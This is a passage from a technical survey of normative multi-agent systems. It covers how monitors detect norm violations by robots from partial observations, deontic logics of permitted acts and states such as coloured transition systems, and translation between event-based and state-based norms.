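Three corridors lead out of *e*, to *a*, *d* and *f*. The camera shows r3 leaving *a* in the second step, so r3 must have moved from *e* to *a* in the first. The monitor can record that move as if a camera had shown it.

Two corridors lead out of *d*, to *a* and *e*, and no later sighting of r2 helps to choose between them. Two joint explanations of the unseen moves remain:

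```
r2 moves d to a,  r3 moves e to a
r2 moves d to e,  r3 moves e to a
```

The monitor records only the actions that all explanations share, so it records r3's move but neither of r2's. But robots occupied both *a* and *e* at the start, so r2 broke the norm whichever way it went. Criado and Such call this a "discovered" violation, because the monitor can establish that r2 performed a forbidden act but not which one. r3's violation is "identified", because the monitor can establish which act r3 performed. If r2 had left *a* for *b* in the second step, the camera would have shown the move, leaving only one joint explanation, and the monitor would have identified both violations.

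A discovered violation is enough to justify stopping an agent or watching it more closely. It may not be enough to set a fine if the fine depends on which act the agent performed. Criado and Such suggest that a system with a presumption of innocence should then assume that the agent broke the least important norm.

Robot r2 could not have complied, because both exits from *d* led to occupied offices and the robots in the example cannot stand still. The paper leaves responsibility aside, but notes that such cases can reveal a badly designed norm, or an agent that got itself into a position where every option was forbidden. The finding against r2 also depends on the rule that robots must move. If r2 could have waited in *d*, that would be a third, permitted explanation, and the monitor could no longer conclude that r2 broke the norm. The finding against r3 would stand, because r3 started in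 *e* and was later in *a*.

Suppose the norm were state-based instead: "no two robots may be in the same office". After the first step, r3 has left *e* and is in *a*. r2 and r3 therefore violate this norm if r2 also went to *a*, but not if r2 went to *e*. The monitor can determine that r2 broke the ban on entering occupied offices, but not whether two robots ended up in the same office.

The monitor can establish that an agent broke a prohibition or fulfilled an obligation even when some actions are unknown. Concluding that nobody performed an act requires information about every agent's action, so the paper's rules leave that verdict undecided if even one is missing.

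### Full and approximate reconstruction

The method above, which searches for every consistent joint action and keeps what they share, is full reconstruction. Its cost grows very quickly. Ten unseen robots with four possible moves each have $4^{10} = 1{,}048{,}576$ joint actions. The paper gives the worst case as

$$O\big(|Ag|^{|D| \times I_D}\big),$$

where $|Ag|$ is the number of agents, $|D|$ the number of action descriptions, and $I_D$ the largest number of ways to fill in one description. The base and the exponent are probably the wrong way round, since the formula gives a constant for a single agent however many actions the search has to try. The cost is exponential either way.

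In approximate reconstruction, the monitor considers each unseen agent separately and lists the actions that fit the states before and after the step. If only one action fits, the monitor records it, adds its preconditions and postconditions to the two states, and goes through the remaining agents again, because the new facts may rule out some of their options. If several actions fit and the norms forbid all of them, the monitor reports a discovered violation. The procedure takes $O(|Ag|^2 \times |D| \times I_D)$ time. For the ten robots, the monitor checks 40 moves per round for at most ten rounds.

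The approximate method ignores concurrent conditions. Suppose the monitor knows that r3 lifted a table, that lifting takes two robots, and that only r2 was close enough to help. With full reconstruction, the monitor would conclude that r2 lifted too, but with the approximate method it would still list waiting as one of r2's possible actions.

Both methods report only violations that occurred, as long as the assumptions hold. If a person carries r3 from *e* to *a*, the assumptions fail, and the monitor records a forbidden move that r3 did not make.

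### How many violations the monitors detect

Criado and Such tested the methods in simulated buildings with random corridors and cameras, where each robot picks a possible move at random. The baseline is a monitor that considers only the actions it observes. Each simulation ran for 100 steps and was repeated 100 times. The large buildings had 3 to 500 offices and 2 to 250 robots. Full reconstruction was too slow for most of these, so they also tested small buildings with 3 to 10 offices and 2 to 5 robots. The table shows the percentage of violations detected, with separate figures for identified and discovered violations under the approximate method.

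| Corridors with cameras | Large: baseline | Large: approximate | Small: baseline | Small: full | Small: approximate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 11 | 14 + 9 | 16 | 32 | 32 + 6 |
| 40% | 31 | 40 + 12 | 32 | 68 | 67 + 5 |
| 60% | 55 | 71 + 10 | 56 | 88 | 88 + 3 |
| 80% | 78 | 91 + 4 | 76 | 99 | 99 + 0 |

For the large buildings, the paper reports an average improvement of 39% relative to the baseline's score. At the four settings in the table, the approximate method detects 12 to 26 percentage points more than the baseline. In the small buildings, it identifies about as many violations as full reconstruction because there is only one norm and moving has no concurrent condition. Its total is often higher, but only because full reconstruction, as the paper defines it, does not look for discovered violations. Full reconstruction could easily find them by checking whether r2 does something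 forbidden in every explanation.

The approximate method identifies far fewer violations when the robots have more possible moves. In large buildings with as many corridors as offices, or about one exit per office, it identifies 98% of violations, compared with 51% for the baseline. When the simulation adds a fifth of the other possible corridors, the method identifies 55% and discovers another 6%, compared with 48% for the baseline.

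A second set of simulations randomly generates actions, norms and up to 500 agents, and includes obligations as well as prohibitions. When the monitor has a 20% chance of observing each action, the baseline detects 18% of violations, while the approximate method identifies 50% and discovers 6%. Even when the monitor sees no actions, the approximate method detects 44%, probably because the simulated agents have few options and the monitor always sees when an agent does nothing. In groups of up to five agents, where actions can depend on each other, full reconstruction detects 50% of violations at the same 20% chance, compared with 37% for the approximate method and 23% for the baseline.

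These figures are for agents that act at random. The experiments do not include robots that try to avoid detection, which could choose moves that leave an innocent explanation possible.

### Monitors that cannot tell states apart

A monitor for norms about conditions can have the opposite problem, receiving a report on every state but being unable to tell a permitted state from a forbidden one. *Monitoring Norm Violations in Multi-Agent Systems* (Bulling, Dastani and Knobbout, 2013) gives a general account of such limits. It models a monitor as a function $m$ that maps the actual run $r$ to the set $m(r)$ of runs that the monitor considers possible. The monitor detects a violation if every run in $m(r)$ violates the norm, and compliance if every run complies. If the set contains both kinds, the verdict is "indifference". The same test detects a violation by r2, since both explanations of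 its move contain one.

A monitor is sound if every violation it detects is real, and complete if it detects every violation. The monitors that Bulling and colleagues study are always sound, because they never rule out the actual run. Each monitor distinguishes runs only by whether they satisfy a single formula of temporal logic. It can therefore be complete only if that formula separates the runs that violate the norm from those that comply, except in trivial cases where every run complies or every run violates.

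Combining several monitors avoids the need for such a question. In the paper's example, two cars approach a bottleneck from opposite sides. The car from the right has priority, and they must never be on the bottleneck together. One monitor checks whether the left car is ever past the bottleneck while the right car is not. If so, the left car must have broken the norm, although nobody saw it enter the bottleneck. But if both cars enter together and leave together, this monitor detects nothing.

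Bulling and colleagues then take three monitors that check whether, as the left car enters, the right car keeps waiting, stays on the bottleneck, or enters too. Each monitor leaves some cases open because it gives the same output for a run with the violation in question as for a run on which the left car never enters. The combined monitor keeps only the runs consistent with all three outputs, and it detects every violation. Deciding whether a given combination is complete for a given norm is PSPACE-complete, as is deciding whether a complete combination exists among the available monitors.

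If better monitors are too expensive, the designer can change the norm. Alechina, Dastani and Logan (2014), in *Norm Approximation for Imperfect Monitors*, do this for conditional norms with deadlines. Their monitor can put a fixed set of queries to each state, and it cannot distinguish two states that give the same answers. Suppose cars drive at 60, 70 or 80 mph, the limit is 60, and a camera shows only whether a car exceeds 70. With $p_1$, $p_2$ and $p_3$ for three successive positions on the road and $s_{70}$ and $s_{80}$ for the speeds, the norm is

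$$(p_1,\ P(p_2 \wedge (s_{70} \vee s_{80})),\ p_3).$$

The camera catches a car at 80. For a car at 60 or 70 the verdict is undefined, because the two look the same.

The method replaces each part of the norm with a formula built from the available queries. An inner approximation $\varphi^-$ holds only in states where $\varphi$ certainly holds, and an outer approximation $\varphi^+$ holds wherever $\varphi$ might. The replacements are

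$$(c,\, O(\varphi),\, d) \;\mapsto\; (c^-,\, O(\varphi^+),\, d^-) \qquad (c,\, P(\varphi),\, d) \;\mapsto\; (c^-,\, P(\varphi^-),\, d^+).$$

The speed limit becomes a ban on exceeding 70 at position 2. An obligation to drive at 60 there becomes an obligation to drive at 60 or 70. (The paper prints the formula for the faster cars at this point, apparently by mistake.) Every violation of the new norm also violates the original, so nobody is sanctioned undeservedly, but drivers at 70 escape sanction. Alechina and colleagues prove that no other norm with this guarantee and the same queries misses fewer violations. Computing the replacement can take exponential time, and they show that no method avoids this if a standard assumption in cryptography holds.

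They also argue that norm-aware agents need to know which norms the system can enforce. A driver who cares only about the fine would then drive at 70.

Criado and Such object that a monitor often has no authority to change the norm, for example when it comes from a contract or from trading law. For the robots, a comparable change would forbid entering an occupied office only when the robot uses a corridor with a camera, and neither r2 nor r3 would break that rule in the first step. But the approximated norm depends less on the details of the system. Alechina and colleagues require it to work in every system that satisfies the same background facts, whereas reconstruction needs an exact list of possible actions. If someone opened a corridor from *d* to an empty office without updating the monitor, the monitor could wrongly report a violation by r2.

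### Which observations each kind of norm needs

To detect a breach of an event-based norm, a monitor needs evidence of the act and, if the norm applies only under a certain condition, of the state before the act. For example, it may need evidence both that a robot entered an office and that another robot was already there. This is probably why the baseline in the office simulation detects only 11% of violations with cameras in 20% of the corridors.

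*Resource-Bounded Norm Monitoring in Multi-agent Systems* (Criado, 2018) gives an example of a norm that forbids opening the window while the air conditioner is on. A monitoring device on the window costs 1 and one on the air conditioner costs 5, but the owner can spend only 5. With just one device, the monitor can track either the window or the air conditioner, so it cannot monitor the norm within the budget. The air conditioner device does cover two other norms, against raising and lowering the temperature. *Bounded-Monitor Placement in Normative Environments* (Krzisch, Oren and Meneguzzi) studies a similar budget problem for monitors that each see part of the state.

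For a state-based norm, the monitor can observe the relevant facts directly or compute them from events. Given a robot's starting location and a sensor that reports every entry and exit through the only door, it can compute whether the robot is in the room. If the sensor misses one event, the result is wrong until the monitor next observes the robot. To avoid this, Criado's monitor assumes a known fact still holds only if no unseen action that was possible at the time could have changed it.

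A monitor can use state evidence in place of a missing event if the event changes something the monitor can establish, and if every event that could explain the change leads to the same verdict. Both conditions hold for r3, whose change of office has only one explanation, and for r2, whose two possible moves were both forbidden. For the clause "the buyer must send payment", the seller's account is not enough, since the parent company may have paid, but the buyer's own bank balance might show whether the buyer did. A monitor cannot use a record of states to detect an event that doesn't change them, such as a transfer that fails without trace.

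## Coloured transition systems: when a bad result makes a bad act

The monitors in the previous section used the effects of an act as evidence that an agent had performed it. In 1988 John-Jules Meyer proposed that effects should also determine whether the act is allowed. In his dynamic deontic logic, an act is forbidden exactly when it leads to a state of violation. If this is right, norms about acts follow from norms about states and need no separate rules.

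Meyer, in *Deontic Dynamic Logic* (2019), looks back on this system and its critics. The system adapts an idea of the logician Alan Ross Anderson, who in 1958 introduced a constant $V$, meaning that something has gone wrong, and defined "$p$ is obligatory" as "the failure of $p$ implies $V$". Meyer applied this to actions using dynamic logic, in which $[\alpha]p$ means that $p$ holds after every execution of the action $\alpha$. With $\overline{\alpha}$ for not doing $\alpha$, the definitions are

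$$F\alpha = [\alpha]V \qquad P\alpha = \neg F\alpha \qquad O\alpha = F\overline{\alpha}.$$

An act is therefore permitted if at least one way of executing it ends without a violation, and obligatory if not doing it is forbidden. Not doing a sequence of two acts means either omitting the first, or doing the first and omitting the second. An obligation to pack the goods and then ship them thus combines an obligation to pack them with an obligation to ship them once they are packed.

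Under these definitions, an act's status depends on which states contain $V$, so two acts with the same outcomes have the same status. In the invoice system, a third party's payment and the buyer's own successful payment both lead to $s_1$, so an obligation on the buyer to pay would make both end in a violation. Recording the payer in the state avoids this, but the norm then applies to a fact instead of an act.

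### Acts that leave an old violation in place

The standard objection to Meyer's definition concerns agents already in violation. Kulicki and colleagues give the example of someone with an overdue debt. If she pays her taxes, gives flowers to a neighbour or repays part of the debt, some of the debt is still overdue afterwards, so all three acts are forbidden under the definition. If she cannot clear the debt at once, every act is forbidden. Every omission is also forbidden, so every act is obligatory as well.

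Meyer accepts that the definition needs refining. In 1994 he, Frank Dignum and Roel Wieringa proposed comparing the states before and after the act:

| Before | After | Status of the act |
|---|---|---|
| no violation | violation | undesirable |
| no violation | no violation | indifferent |
| violation | violation | indifferent |
| violation | no violation | desirable |

Paying taxes while in debt is now indifferent instead of wrong, but so are repaying half the debt and spending the money on a car. Their other device, a separate violation constant for each norm, can help. A designer could write one norm against any overdue debt and another against an overdue debt of more than £10,000. For someone who owes £20,000, repaying half ends the second violation, while buying a car ends neither.

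In an earlier application to databases, whether an act caused a violation depended on the state before the act. In Meyer's example, an update that takes a bank balance below zero causes a violation if the account was not already in violation. Later withdrawals from the overdrawn account do not trigger this rule again.

### Marking the acts themselves

Another objection is that in Meyer's logic, whether a sequence of acts is permitted depends only on its end, so a harmless last step can excuse an earlier crime. If opening a door is permitted after killing the president, then killing the president and then opening the door is permitted too.

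As an alternative, van der Meyden's *The Dynamic Logic of Permission* (1990; journal version 1996) marks the transitions directly. Each transition is either green (permitted) or red (forbidden), and a sequence is green only if all its steps are. The killing is a red step, so nothing that follows can make the sequence green.

Because an action can have several executions, van der Meyden distinguishes two kinds of permission. An action is permitted if some execution of it is green, and freely permitted if all of them are. Pucella and Weissman, in *Reasoning about Dynamic Policies*, illustrate this with Alice, who can get a file by downloading it or by copying it from a disk. If only copying is green, "download or copy" is permitted but not freely permitted. Meyer's logic has only the weaker kind. It derives permission to post or burn a letter from permission to post it, which sounds as if burning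 the letter is also allowed. According to van der Meyden, legal information systems need both kinds.

This approach avoids the problem with the debt, since paying taxes can be green no matter what the taxpayer owes. However, the logic colours only transitions, so a designer cannot use a colour to mark the overdue debt itself as wrong.

### Separate colours for states and transitions

Marek Sergot and Robert Craven use coloured transition systems, in which each state and each transition is either green or red. They also developed nC+, a language in which a designer describes the effects of actions, the persistence of facts, and which states and transitions are red. It extends C+, an existing language for actions and their effects.

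In their 2023 paper with Piotr Kulicki and Robert Trypuz, the designer instead starts with an ordinary transition system and a separate list of norms, and the norms determine the colours. This works for any transition system, including those written without nC+. The logic uses the following notation:

- $\Box p$ means that $p$ holds in every state of the system.
- $\Box_{\to}\varphi$ means that every transition out of the current state is of type $\varphi$.
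- $0{:}p$ and $1{:}p$ mean that $p$ holds in the state before a transition and in the state after it, respectively.

With $\mathit{red}_s$ and $\mathit{green}_s$ for the colours of states, and $\mathit{red}_t$ and $\mathit{green}_t$ for those of transitions, the norms are:

| | Condition $p$ | Transition type $\varphi$ |
|---|---|---|
| Forbidden | $\Box(p \to \mathit{red}_s)$ | $\Box_{\to}(\varphi \to \mathit{red}_t)$ |
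| Obligatory | $\Box(\mathit{green}_s \to p)$ | $\Box_{\to}(\mathit{green}_t \to \varphi)$ |

A condition is forbidden if every state in which it holds is red, and obligatory if it holds in every green state. A type of transition is forbidden in the current state if every transition of that type from that state is red, and obligatory if every green transition from that state is of that type. State norms are therefore global, while transition norms can differ from state to state.

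Many colourings can satisfy the same norms, including one that makes everything red. Kulicki and colleagues use the most permissive one, which makes a state or transition red only if the norms require it. There is exactly one such colouring because the conditions in the norms refer to facts and acts but not to colours.

So far, nothing connects the two sets of colours. The connection is the green-green-green constraint:

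$$\mathit{green}_s \to \Box_{\to}(\mathit{green}_t \to 1{:}\mathit{green}_s)$$

In a coloured transition system, a green transition from a green state always leads to a green state. Equivalently, any transition from a green state to a red state must be red. This keeps Meyer's idea that a bad result makes a bad act, but only for agents that start from an acceptable state. In such a state, an obligation that $p$ hold implies an obligation to act in a way that results in $p$, so a norm about conditions gives rise to a norm about acts.

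In earlier work on nC+, every coloured system had to satisfy the constraint. The 2023 paper makes it optional by defining a second, stricter colour for transitions:

$$\mathit{red}^{\dagger}_t = \mathit{red}_t \vee (0{:}\mathit{green}_s \wedge 1{:}\mathit{red}_s)$$

A transition is red in this sense if a norm forbids it outright or if it goes from a green state to a red one. Kulicki and colleagues still regard the constraint as a fundamental principle and expect the stricter colour to be of most interest.

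### A safe action that misses the deadline

Their first example is a construction contract. The builder must finish the work by a deadline, avoid accidents and use only safe methods. The last requirement is a norm about acts, and the other two are norms about conditions. From the starting state, a safe action leads to the deadline with the work finished or unfinished. An unsafe action can also have either result, or cause an accident that leaves the work unfinished.

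| Action | Result | Colour of the resulting state | Transition under the explicit norms | Transition with green-green-green |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| safe | work finished | green | green | green |
| safe | deadline missed | red | green | red |
| unsafe | work finished | green | red | red |
| unsafe | deadline missed | red | red | red |
| unsafe | accident | red | red | red |

The third row shows why transitions need their own colours. Cutting corners breaks the contract even if the building is finished on time and nobody gets hurt. The constraint changes only the second row, where the builder worked safely but missed the deadline.

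Meyer's original definition cannot reproduce these verdicts, because it gives every execution of an action the same verdict. *Alternative Reductions for Dynamic Deontic Logics*, the abstract of a talk, distinguishes a version that forbids an action if every execution leads to a violation from one that forbids it if at least one does. The first version permits the builder's unsafe work because it might end well, and the second forbids the builder's safe work because it might end late. Neither version separates safe from unsafe work here without extra facts in the state.

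The constraint judges each transition separately, which is a problem for the builder, who chooses the action but not its outcome. The green transition in the first row and the red one in the second begin with the same choice. Kulicki and colleagues raise a similar issue about a norm that forbids an unsafe act only if it causes an accident. They leave open whether such norms are reasonable and refer to other work on "absence of moral luck". Their own constraint also makes the verdict on safe work depend on luck.

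The colour of a transition also does not show who was at fault. Suppose that in the invoice system the state $s_2$, where the invoice is due and unsettled, is red. The transition from $s_0$ to $s_2$ is then also red, but it is labelled *deadline*, an event that no agent performs. For systems of several agents, Sergot and Craven give each agent its own colours, and operators for agency can express whether a particular agent was responsible for a red transition. The 2023 paper omits these.

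The conditional norm in the contract, "if the deadline has passed, the work is finished", also shows a limit of state obligations in this logic. Even in the state where the builder has missed the deadline, it does not follow that the work ought to be finished, because state obligations are global and the starting state is green although the work is unfinished there. A conditional norm about transitions, however, does yield an obligation once its condition holds. This is another reason why an agent deciding what to do next cannot rely on state norms alone.

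### Half a debt or a car

In the other example, a person has an overdue debt of £20,000 and £10,000 in cash. She can buy a car, which leaves the whole debt unpaid, or repay half. A norm forbids overdue debts, so her current state and both possible results are red. Intuitively, she ought to repay what she can. The table shows the colour of each transition under each rule when that rule alone is added to the norm.

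| Rule | Buys a car | Repays half |
|---|---|---|
| no further rule | green | green |
| Meyer's principle: any transition to a red state is red | red | red |
| green-green-green | green | green |
| recovery constraint | green | green |
| conditional norm on repayment | red | green |

The green-green-green constraint deliberately applies only to transitions from green states. It therefore does not forbid partial repayment, which Meyer's principle forbids, but it also gives no guidance to an agent already in violation.

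Kulicki and colleagues therefore consider a recovery constraint for red states. A transition from a red state to another red state is itself red if the agent could instead have taken a green transition to a green state:

$$\mathit{red}^{\ddagger}_t = \mathit{red}_t \vee \big(0{:}\mathit{red}_s \wedge 1{:}\mathit{red}_s \wedge 0{:}\Diamond_{\to}(1{:}\mathit{green}_s \wedge \mathit{green}_t)\big)$$

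Here $\Diamond_{\to}$ means that at least one transition from the current state has the given type. The recovery constraint does not help in the example because £10,000 cannot clear the debt, so no green state is within reach.

The recovery constraint also gives odd results in similar cases. Suppose she has £20,000 in cash and can repay everything in one step. Buying a car is now red, but so is every other step that leaves some debt, including paying her taxes first or giving flowers to the neighbour, so the original objection to Meyer's principle returns once she has enough money. With £19,999 she could not clear the debt, and the constraint would let her spend it all on a car. It also would not apply if she had to move the money between accounts before paying, since the green state would then be two steps away. Kulicki and colleagues say that the constraint can reasonably be disputed and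 may be unsuitable in some circumstances, especially with several agents.

The conditional norm gives the intended verdicts:

$$\Box\big(\mathit{overdue}(X) \wedge \neg\mathit{cash}(0) \to \Box_{\to}(\neg\mathit{pays\_debt} \to \mathit{red}_t)\big)$$

In words, if someone has an overdue debt of amount $X$ and some cash, every transition in which she makes no repayment is red. Buying the car is therefore red, and repaying half of the debt is still green. So in this model, anyone with an overdue debt and money to spend is forbidden to buy a car.

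However, the formula depends on her having only two options. If she could also pay her taxes, give flowers or do nothing, each of those transitions would be red unless she made a repayment in the same step. The formula is also too lenient, because *pays_debt* doesn't specify an amount. The paper's English wording requires her to pay as much as she can, but a person who repays £1,000 and spends £9,000 on a cheaper car satisfies the formula. A designer could fix this by requiring that the remaining debt equal the old debt minus the available cash, but she would then have to hand over all her money at once, leaving nothing for taxes or food.

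Much of the trouble comes from judging one step at a time. "Repay what you can" normally gives a debtor time to do other things before repaying. The conditional obligations with deadlines described earlier can express this, but a norm on a single transition requires repayment immediately.

The other difficulty is that red is a single colour, so owing £10,000 counts as no better than owing £20,000. Sergot and Craven have a refinement that orders states by how well they comply with the norms. Whether it would help depends on how the designer writes the norms. The example has one norm against owing £20,000 and another against owing £10,000, so each of the two states breaks one norm, and counting broken norms would rank them equally. With a norm against any overdue debt and another against a debt above £10,000, the state after partial repayment would rank higher because it would break only the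 first.

### Norms on types of state change

The constraints on red and green states all compare the state before a transition with the state after it. Hjelmblom, in *Norm-regulated Transition System Situations* (2013), builds norms from this comparison for any condition $d$. If $d$ is "the robot is in the room", there are four types of change:

| Type | $d$ before | $d$ after | The robot |
|---|---|---|---|
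| I | true | true | stays inside |
| II | false | true | goes in |
| III | true | false | goes out |
| IV | false | false | stays outside |

A norm can forbid any combination of these types, which gives 16 combinations. Hjelmblom discards those that contain both I and III or both II and IV. Forbidding both I and III, for example, would forbid a robot already inside from either staying or leaving, so every event would be forbidden just because the robot was inside. Nine combinations remain, one of which forbids nothing, so there are eight meaningful kinds of norm.

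Forbidding only type II bans the robot from entering the room, while forbidding only type I requires a robot already inside to leave. Forbidding both types bans every step that ends with the robot in the room, so the rule "the robot must not be in the room" combines an entry ban with a duty to leave. Hjelmblom represents a norm about a state this way.

The same scheme also helps compare the constraints on colours. Let $d$ be "the state is red". Green-green-green forbids type II, and Meyer's principle forbids types I and II. The recovery constraint forbids type I, but only if a permitted transition of type III is available.

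Kulicki and colleagues illustrate this difference with two norms. A norm on states forbids having the window open while the heating is on, and a norm on transitions forbids any step that results in this combination. For someone whose current state is green, the two norms have the same effect, provided that the state norm is combined with green-green-green. But if the window is already open and the heating on, only the transition norm requires the person to close the window or turn off the heating.

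Pucella and Weissman use a similar form to reason about changes of policy. Their operators grant or revoke permission for every transition from states that meet one condition to states that meet another. Granting every transition from "Alice is at school" to "Alice is at home" permits her to cycle home. The grant covers only single transitions, so it does not permit her to go from school to the docks to buy beer and then home.

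These norms fall between the two families. Like event-based norms, they concern transitions, but they identify a transition by the states at either end and ignore its label. The change is still of type II even if someone carries the robot into the room. Hjelmblom notes that his framework can forbid a named act only if the state records an agent's last act. The framework also assumes that each event comes from one agent and has exactly one outcome, so the builder's safe action, which may or may not meet the deadline, would have to be split into two actions.

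### Listing every acceptable transition

An agent that knows one of its obligations does not necessarily know how to comply with all of them. The builder is obliged to work safely, but safe work that misses the deadline is red under green-green-green. Kulicki and colleagues therefore define a complete obligation, which describes exactly the acceptable transitions from the current state:

$$\mathit{Obl}\,\varphi = \Box_{\to}(\varphi \leftrightarrow \mathit{green}_t)$$

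Under an ordinary obligation, $\mathit{green}_t$ implies $\varphi$, but a transition of type $\varphi$ can still be red for some other reason. Under a complete obligation, every transition of type $\varphi$ is green and every other transition is red. If the only norm forbids drinking and driving together, the complete obligation is "do not drink or do not drive". An agent can choose either part and is then free in everything that part leaves open, so someone who decides not to drink may drive or not.

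Another version uses the stricter colour $\mathit{green}^{\dagger}_t$. For the builder, this complete obligation is to act safely with the result that the work is finished. The agent no longer has to combine the contract's three norms, because the obligation already takes all of them into account. But the obligation describes transitions, and the agent has to choose an action. Safe work is the only action that can lead to the one acceptable transition, but it may not do so. The builder can therefore rule out unsafe work, all of whose outcomes are red, but has no action that guarantees compliance.

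The list also covers only the next step. Suppose each transition in the contract lasts a week, the job takes two weeks and the deadline is four weeks away. A builder who spends the first three weeks safely sweeping the yard makes three green transitions between green states. In the fourth week no action can finish the job, so every transition is red and the list is empty. Sweeping in the third week made the deadline impossible to meet, but that transition was green. Van der Meyden's logic would allow a check at the start of the third week, because it can express whether some sequence of green steps leads to a finished building.

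Even a search over sequences cannot help if the colour of a step should depend on what came before it. In the coloured systems, a transition has the same colour however the system reached the state where the transition starts. Colouring single transitions therefore cannot distinguish the invoice that was paid and reversed from the one that was never paid, unless the state records the earlier payment. Kulicki and colleagues acknowledge that colouring whole runs would be more precise and suggest then extending the logic with features of a temporal logic such as CTL, but they do not develop this version.

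## ESI: both kinds of norm in one institution

The coloured systems in the previous section evaluate states and transitions, but they do not record obligations created by earlier events. InstAL does, although an obligation in its original version can only require an event. In 2013 De Vos and colleagues proposed ESI, which combines InstAL's rules for events with norms about conditions taken from the organisational framework OperA.

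An ESI institution has ten parts:

$$\langle \mathcal{A}, \mathcal{J}, \mathcal{E}, \mathcal{F}, \mathcal{C}, \mathcal{G}, \mathcal{LA}, \mathcal{LC}, \mathcal{SC}, \Delta \rangle$$

Five of the components make up an InstAL institution: the events $\mathcal{E}$, the fluents $\mathcal{F}$, the consequence relation $\mathcal{C}$, the generation function $\mathcal{G}$ and the initial state $\Delta$. $\mathcal{A}$ lists the participants. The other four components follow OperA. $\mathcal{J}$ lists the roles, which determine what a participant may do, and the last three are functions for landmarks and scenes.

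A landmark is a condition that the system as a whole should reach or avoid. A scene is a stage of the institution's business that leads the participants from one landmark to the next. $\mathcal{LA}$ specifies the condition for reaching each landmark, and $\mathcal{LC}$ specifies the effects of reaching it. When the participants complete a landmark or a scene, $\mathcal{SC}$ selects the next one and records it as an obligation.

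### One event in three phases

Suppose a buyer has left a deposit with a seller. The landmark *exchanged* requires that the goods have been delivered and the invoice settled. The next landmark, *closed*, requires that the buyer has the deposit back. The goods have arrived, and now the bank credits the seller's account. ESI computes the next state as follows.

| Phase | Functions | Result |
|---|---|---|
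| 1. Direct effects | $\mathcal{G}$, $\mathcal{C}$ | The credit counts as settling the invoice, so *settled* starts to hold. This gives an intermediate state. |
| 2. Landmarks | $\mathcal{LA}$ | *Delivered* and *settled* both hold in the intermediate state, so the system has reached *exchanged*. |
| 3. Progress | $\mathcal{LC}$, $\mathcal{SC}$ | The seller loses permission to involve a debt collector. The closing scene begins, with an obligation to reach *closed*. |

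No rule links the bank's credit directly to the deposit. The obligation arises because a condition now holds, and it would also have arisen if the money had come before the goods.

In the original InstAL, a designer could write two rules for this, one that creates the obligation when the invoice is settled after delivery and one for the opposite order. But if the buyer pays cash on delivery, a single event both delivers the goods and settles the invoice. InstAL tests the conditions of its rules in the state before the event, where neither fluent holds, so neither rule applies and the seller can keep the deposit unless the designer adds a third rule. ESI tests the landmark in the intermediate state, so the designer doesn't need an extra rule.

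ESI is only a sketch, however, and its source is a two-page abstract that reports no implementation. De Vos and colleagues planned to build one with answer set programming and expected the mapping to be "relatively straightforward". They promised a legal case study, but the abstract does not include one. It also does not define who owes an obligation to reach a landmark, when that obligation falls due or what counts as violating it. In the deposit example, a designer would still have to decide whether the seller is at fault if the bank loses the refund.

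The printed definition of a trace also contains a slip. It starts from an empty state but lets events take effect only if the state contains the fluent *live*, so, taken literally, it would never allow an institution to start.

### Recording events in the state

De Vos and colleagues believe that translation between the two kinds of norm is sometimes impossible, but they give no example. The usual way to translate an event-based norm into a state-based one is to add a fluent that records that the event has happened, like *sent* in the invoice example. How much the state has to record depends on the norm.

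| The norm depends on | The state must record | Number of values |
|---|---|---|
| whether an event has ever occurred | one fluent | 2 |
| which of $n$ events occurred last | the last event, if any | $n + 1$ |
| whether an event occurred more than $k$ times | a count from 0 to $k$, or "more" | $k + 2$ |
| the order in which $n$ events first occurred | the sequence so far | 326 for $n = 5$ |

A permanent fluent such as *entered* cannot record repeated events, because it is already true when the robot enters a second time. A fluent that holds only in the state right after an entry can record each one. Counting entries requires more states. If each of six robots may enter a room at most three times, each robot's count needs five values (zero, one, two, three, and more than three), which gives $5^6 = 15{,}625$ combinations for the six robots.

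Recording the order of events can increase the number of states even further. Five fluents that record whether each of five events has occurred give 32 combinations, compared with 326 if the state also records their order. But few norms require the state to distinguish every possible order. Checking that a contract was approved, then signed, then carried out only requires recording the last stage reached and whether anyone skipped one.

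Some norms need more memory than any fixed number of fluents can provide. Suppose a shop must never have issued more refunds than it has made sales, and its bookkeeping fluents have $K$ possible combinations. Histories with $0, 1, \ldots, K$ sales number $K+1$, so two of them, with $i$ and $j$ sales and $i < j$, must leave the same combination. The fluents cannot distinguish these two histories from then on, yet $j$ refunds are allowed after $j$ sales and forbidden after $i$. The norm therefore cannot be translated into a finite set of fluents. An InstAL or ESI institution with finitely many fluents has the same limit, so this example does not favour ESI.

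Roshankish and Fornara (2024), in *How to Formalize Different Types of Norms in Multi-agent Systems*, use a version of the Milan traffic rule in which a driver who enters the restricted zone must pay 5 euros by midnight. They argue, more narrowly, that "being inside the zone" cannot replace "entering the zone" as the norm's trigger, because the deadline depends on when the driver entered.

They are right that being inside does not show the time of entry, but a designer can add a fluent that does. If one payment covers the whole day, a single fluent *fee_open*, which starts at the first entry and ends with the payment, is enough. If the driver instead has 24 hours from each entry to pay, the state must store a separate deadline for every unpaid entry. The translation is still possible, but the state then contains something close to a log of events.

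### Forbidding every event that leads to a bad state

The reverse translation replaces a forbidden condition $p$ with bans on events, together with a duty to end $p$ if it already holds. In state $s$, it forbids event $e$ if $e$ can lead to a state where $p$ holds:

$$\exists s' : (s, s') \in R_e \ \text{and}\ p \text{ holds in } s'$$

This resembles the green-green-green constraint on coloured transition systems, and it requires the designer to know the effects of every event in every state. If someone installs a second door, the ban on entering through the first no longer keeps the robot out, but the rule "the robot must not be in the room" needs no change.

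Events with several possible outcomes cause the same problem here as in Meyer's logic. The formula forbids even the builder's safe work, because that work might finish late.

An action's effects can also depend on what other agents do at the same time. For example, a rule may allow at most four people in a lift. With three people inside, one more may enter, but if two enter together there are five. The translation must therefore forbid the joint action, and someone must decide which of the two broke the rule.

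For the invoice, the translated norm would forbid the deadline itself, which no agent controls. A useful translation has to require a particular agent to pay before the deadline, and the translator has to choose that agent because the original clause does not specify one.

### A translation that changes the model

Temporal logic offers a more favourable result. In *Action versus state based logics for transition systems*, De Nicola and Vaandrager (1990) present a logic whose formulas describe actions. They prove that it has essentially the same expressive power as CTL\*, a logic that describes states and includes both CTL and linear temporal logic. The proof translates systems with labelled transitions into systems with labelled states and back, and translates the formulas in both directions so that true formulas remain true.

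A simple way to move labels from transitions to states is to split each arrow in two and put a new state in the middle that carries the event's name. The invoice system has four states and seven arrows, counting the two *wait* loops, so the result has eleven states. The clause "the buyer must send payment by the deadline" then becomes

$$\neg E(\neg \mathit{buyer\_sends}\ \mathbf{U}\ \mathit{deadline}),$$

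which means that no path reaches the deadline without the buyer having sent payment first. This formula is about states, but only because the states now record events.

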